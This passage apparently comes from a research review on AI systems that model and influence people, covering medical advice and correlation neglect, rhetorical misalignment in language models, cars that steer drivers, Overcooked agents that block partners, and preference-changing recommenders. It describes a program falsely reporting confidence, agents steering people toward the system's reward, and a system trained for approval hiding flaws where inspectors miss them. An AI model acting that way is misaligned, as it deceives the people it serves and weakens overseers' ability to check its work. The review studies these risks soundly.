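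| Blood test | Right confidence | Doctor hears the program's overall confidence | Doctor hears only the new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Slightly favors the disease (+0.5) | 82% | 92% | 82% |
| Slightly against the disease (−0.5) | 62% | 82% | 62% |

In the last row, the blood test should make the doctor less confident. The program correctly reports 62%, but the doctor takes this as further support, and their confidence rises from 73% to 82%. A better message would be that the program's reading of the same X-ray matches the doctor's, and that the only new evidence is a blood test pointing slightly the other way.

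Amin and colleagues recommend training systems to predict what people miss instead of what they already know. Such a system needs a model of the person's knowledge, like the one Kambhampati proposed for robots. If that model wrongly shows, for example, that a doctor has seen an X-ray, the system will leave out the most important evidence.

A program that knows about the doctor's bias can use that knowledge to give clearer advice or to deceive. With no blood test, it could offset the bias by falsely reporting 50% confidence, and a doctor who double-counts would stay at the correct 73%. But a doctor who knew that the program had read the same X-ray would take the 50% as a sign that their own reading was wrong. Amin and colleagues also cite a 2022 proof by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin that a persuader can fully exploit correlation neglect to manipulate what people believe.

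### Wording that leads to worse decisions

Language models can trigger biases without anyone intending it. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) study cases where the way a model presents information leads people to make bad decisions. They measure this as the difference between the payoff a perfectly rational reader would get from a text and the payoff a real reader gets.

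The participants were 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. In each of 939 trials, a participant answered a question from the US medical licensing exam, read an analysis by one of eight language models, and could then change their answer. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. Averaged across the models, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 2.8% of trials. The rate was zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.4% for GPT-5.1, and 6.6% for the worst of the small models.

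One participant correctly judged that a patient with earwax but good hearing had no problem, then changed the answer because the analysis raised the possibility of undiagnosed hearing loss. The researchers see this as consistent with loss aversion. Deference to the AI as an authority was the most common pattern in the explanations they coded (59%).

These results show that the analyses sometimes did harm, but not that their wording caused it. A wrong analysis can mislead a rational reader too, and people who started with the right answer abandoned it more often when the model's answer was wrong (10.3%) than when it was right (5.6%). In 19 trials, people switched to a wrong answer even though the model's answer was right, which is harder to explain by the model's conclusion alone. But no group read the same facts in neutral language or reconsidered without reading anything.

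To separate wording from content, Cheng and colleagues gave every model the same neutral factual claims to present. They then had another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, play two readers, one told to reason rationally and one told to show common biases. The table gives the two readers' accuracy for four of the models.

| Model that wrote the text | "Rational" reader | "Biased" reader |
|---|---|---|
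| GPT-5.1 | 92.3% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.6% | 94.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.1% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.1% | 74.0% |

Only the small models produced a clear gap, and even that gap is hard to interpret. If the texts had contained the same information, the "rational" reader should have done equally well with all of them, but its accuracy ranged from 75% to 94% across the eight models. The small models may have dropped or garbled some of the claims. The readers were also simulated, and a language model told to act biased may not err as people do. The controlled test is therefore weak evidence about human readers, and it suggests that this problem was already small in the larger models of 2025.

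### Cars that plan for their effect on drivers

Physical actions can influence people as well. A driver who starts to move into the next lane expects the car behind to slow down. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, gave a simulated car this ability. If u is the car's planned maneuver and h\*(u) is the driver's predicted response, the car chooses the u that maximizes

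R_car(u, h\*(u)).

The car predicts how the driver would respond to each maneuver it considers, assuming the driver acts to get the best result for themselves, then picks the maneuver whose predicted outcome is best for the car. The driver's rewards, such as those for staying in lane, keeping up speed and avoiding collisions, came from inverse reinforcement learning on one person's driving.

Ten licensed drivers then used a simple simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In some trials, the researchers rewarded the car for having a particular effect on the driver:

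| Intended effect | What the car did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the driver down | Merged in front | Drivers went slower (p < .0001) |
| Make the driver move left or right | Blocked two lanes | Drivers moved the intended way (p < .001 or better) |
| Make the driver go first at an intersection | Backed up slightly | More drivers went first (p < .0001) |

Nobody had programmed these maneuvers. Backing up emerged from the planning because the car predicted that the driver would respond by going ahead.

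Drivers' responses didn't match the predictions exactly, but the car still got the effects it aimed for. Its model of drivers was crude because it came from one driver and assumed that people can foresee the car's plan and choose the best response. A system can therefore influence people without an accurate model of their biases. The experiment did not test whether the influence was good for the drivers. The method treats both letting someone go first and cutting in to make them brake as ways to earn reward, though letting them go first may be a favor and cutting in usually is not.

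The journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), also had the car test drivers to learn about them. It might inch into an intersection to see whether the other driver was paying attention. This worked much better than passive observation, but it can force an attentive driver to react just so the car can learn something.

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that planning of this kind was making cars more aggressive, and proposes adding courtesy to the car's goals. For example, suppose cutting in saves the car three seconds but delays the driver behind by five. A car that counts only its own time will cut in, but one that also counts the other driver's lost time at more than 60% of its own will wait. To apply this rule, the car needs a human model to predict how much time the other driver would lose.

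Influence can also extend to a whole road network. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes ways to reduce congestion by sending some automated cars on longer routes or by pricing automated rides so that passengers spread out. In traffic simulations, the best such arrangement cut average delay to a quarter of what it was in the worst case where everyone chose routes selfishly. A lower average can still leave some travelers with longer trips, so a planner that minimizes total delay also decides who gets the longer trips.

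### Steering a partner in the kitchen

The cars used a model in which drivers respond rationally. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) examines whether an agent can learn from recordings alone to steer partners who play badly toward better strategies.

Their method, offline reinforcement learning, uses recorded games to estimate how much reward each action leads to, and lowers its estimates for actions that the recordings don't support. It can combine parts of different games. For example, a cook in one game puts down a plate by mistake, and a cook in another sees a plate nearby, picks it up and serves a soup. The agent can infer that leaving a plate near its partner may get the partner to serve, although nobody in the recordings did this on purpose.

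The first agent learned from 25 games of Overcooked between people. The researchers then changed the reward so that in one kitchen, soups counted double if the human partner delivered them, and in another, if they contained only tomatoes. Ten people played with this agent and several others. It scored higher than agents trained to copy human play and higher than fictitious co-play, which had the advantage of training in a simulator. In one game, it left a plate beside a player who was carrying an onion, and the player dropped the onion and served the soup.

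The second agent also continually estimated its partner's strategy. When tomato soups were worth double, it blocked the way to the onions only while its partner seemed to be heading there. It scored higher with people than a similar agent that had a memory of the game but wasn't separately trained to represent its partner's strategy.

Hong and colleagues tested whether this agent was just better at cooking. They paired each agent with a scripted partner that always fetched onions and couldn't be influenced. All the agents scored about the same, so this agent's advantage with people probably came from changing what they did. The researchers also report that scores rose between the first and last 100 timesteps, but this is weaker evidence of influence because every round starts with empty pots and the first soups take time.

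The researchers measured good play by the new scoring rule, and by that measure the agent improved its partners' play. A person who knew that tomato soups were worth double might have switched without being blocked, but the agent had no way to tell them. If the person had a good reason to want onion soup, the same blocking would have hindered them. The researchers warn that influence toward the wrong objective can harm people, as when recommender systems waste their time.

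### The case against human models

Some researchers conclude that the most capable systems should not model people at all, or at least that the field should learn how to build systems that don't. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue for this in *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay from February 2019. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could match people across most kinds of thinking, rather than with cars that predict braking. Much research on making AGI safe relies on learning human values from what people say, do or approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant give several reasons for caution about such designs. As MIRI's *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019) summarizes it, they want researchers to start prioritizing "approaches that work well in the absence of human models". (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks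 of advanced AI.)

Giving a system a model of people makes its work harder to check. Suppose a system designs a bridge and engineers inspect the plans. If the system knows only physics, its flaws are no more likely to be where the engineers don't look than anywhere else. If it also has a model of the engineers, and training has rewarded it for their approval, it may produce plans whose flaws are the ones they overlook. Their approval is then much weaker evidence that the bridge is safe.

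Suppose one design in ten has a serious flaw, and inspectors catch 95% of flaws and never reject a sound design. The chance that an approved design has a serious flaw is then 0.005/0.905, or about 0.6%. If the system's flaws are the kind that inspectors catch only 20% of the time, the chance rises to 0.08/0.98, or about 8%, though the inspectors see nothing unusual in either case.

Better models of people would make this problem worse, even though they would reduce the errors a system makes in inferring goals when it assumes people are rational. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that human models are hard to avoid, and they don't offer a worked-out alternative. A system that designs bridges could conceivably know only about materials and loads, but a personal assistant that knew nothing about people would be of little use.

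### Preferences that the system can change

Even a perfect model of what someone wants now may not tell a system what to do if its actions will change what that person wants. Micah Carroll, the lead author of the 2019 Overcooked study, and other researchers address this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They replace the single, fixed reward that reinforcement learning usually assumes with a family of rewards, R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current preferences, which the system's actions can change. The same event can then be good by one set of preferences and bad by another, so the designer has to decide which set counts.

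Suppose, for illustration, that someone values an evening away from a video app at 5 and an evening spent watching at 2. If the app gets this person to watch for two evenings, their tastes change and they value each later evening of watching at 8. Over ten evenings, the totals are:

| Preferences that count | Leave the person alone | Encourage watching every evening |
|---|---|---|
| Those at the start | 50 | 20 |
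| Those held on each evening | 50 | 68 |
| Those at the end | 50 | 80 |

An app that learns from nightly ratings is in effect using the middle row, so it has an incentive to change the person's tastes, even if nobody designed it to do so. The 2024 paper shows that existing alignment methods can systematically reward questionable influence in this way.

Counting only the starting preferences would solve the problem here, but it would also rule out influence that people welcome. The numbers would be the same if the videos were piano practice, which is dull for two evenings and then rewarding, and most people would want a teacher to encourage them to practice. The paper compares eight ways to define what a system should aim for, and finds that each may either allow undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. A rule against changing anyone's preferences would be too cautious, since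 almost any useful assistant changes what people want to some extent.

### Would leaving out the model help?

A system can learn to exploit people without an explicit model of them, which is one reply to Kumar and Garrabrant. The first agent that Hong and colleagues trained had no component that predicted human behavior. It learned which actions led to reward, and some of those actions worked only because of how people respond. The video app could likewise learn from ratings alone that certain clips keep people watching. Removing the explicit model may make matters worse, because designers could have inspected its predictions or blocked plans that relied on someone's weakness.

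This reply is limited because the agent learned from recordings of people. Its behavior shows that leaving out an explicit model is not enough, but it doesn't show what would happen if a system had no human data or feedback at all. The bridge designer that models only physics is closer to what Kumar and Garrabrant have in mind. The second kitchen experiment also partly supports their concern, since the agent that represented its partner's strategy was better at steering people than the agents that didn't.

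Another reply is that a system without a model of humans can do harm by accident. The medical program that truthfully reported 62% made the doctor more confident when it should have made them less confident, and only a program that could predict this effect could adjust its presentation to prevent it. Similarly, a car can't avoid making another driver brake unless it can predict how hard that driver will have to brake.

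Which argument matters more depends on how the system is used and who can check its work. The benefits of a human model probably outweigh the added risk when an adviser gives a doctor information that the doctor can verify. Kumar and Garrabrant's caution is much harder to dismiss when a very capable system is rewarded for approval during training and nobody can fully check its plans.

### Telling help from manipulation

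Help and manipulation both change a person's behavior, so a change in behavior alone is not enough to tell them apart. A rise in the system's reward is not enough either, unless that reward matches what the person wants. Four other kinds of evidence would be more informative.

| Question | Evidence of help | Evidence of manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the person do better by goals they had set beforehand? | Yes | No, or only by the system's measure |
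| Are the person's beliefs more accurate afterwards? | Yes | No, or only about what suits the system |
| Does the effect last once the person knows how the system is influencing them? | Yes | It fades, or the person objects |
| What happens when the system's reward conflicts with the person's goal? | It still serves the person | It steers the person toward its reward |

No single answer is decisive. A reminder may help without changing any beliefs, and someone may object to good advice. The person's earlier goals are also a poor guide when the influence changes what they want, as in the piano example. Researchers could ask people before the lessons whether they would welcome the change, and again some time after the lessons had ended.

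The kitchen experiment could test several of these points. Researchers would pay some players extra for tomato soup and others extra for onion soup, while always rewarding the agent for tomato soup. In some rounds, the agent would block the onions, and in others it would only display a message about the tomato bonus. If it also blocked players who earned more from onions, it would be increasing its own reward at their expense. If the message worked as well as blocking for the players who benefited from tomatoes, the blocking would be unnecessary.

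An experiment with language models could ask people to answer medical questions and then either reconsider without help or read the same facts in one of three forms: neutral wording, a model's usual wording, or wording adapted to known biases. Half of those who read the adapted version would also learn how and why the system had adapted it. If harmful switches occurred in 2.8% of trials with the usual wording and 1.4% with the neutral wording, researchers would need about 1,650 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Cheng and colleagues had 939 trials in total, across eight models.
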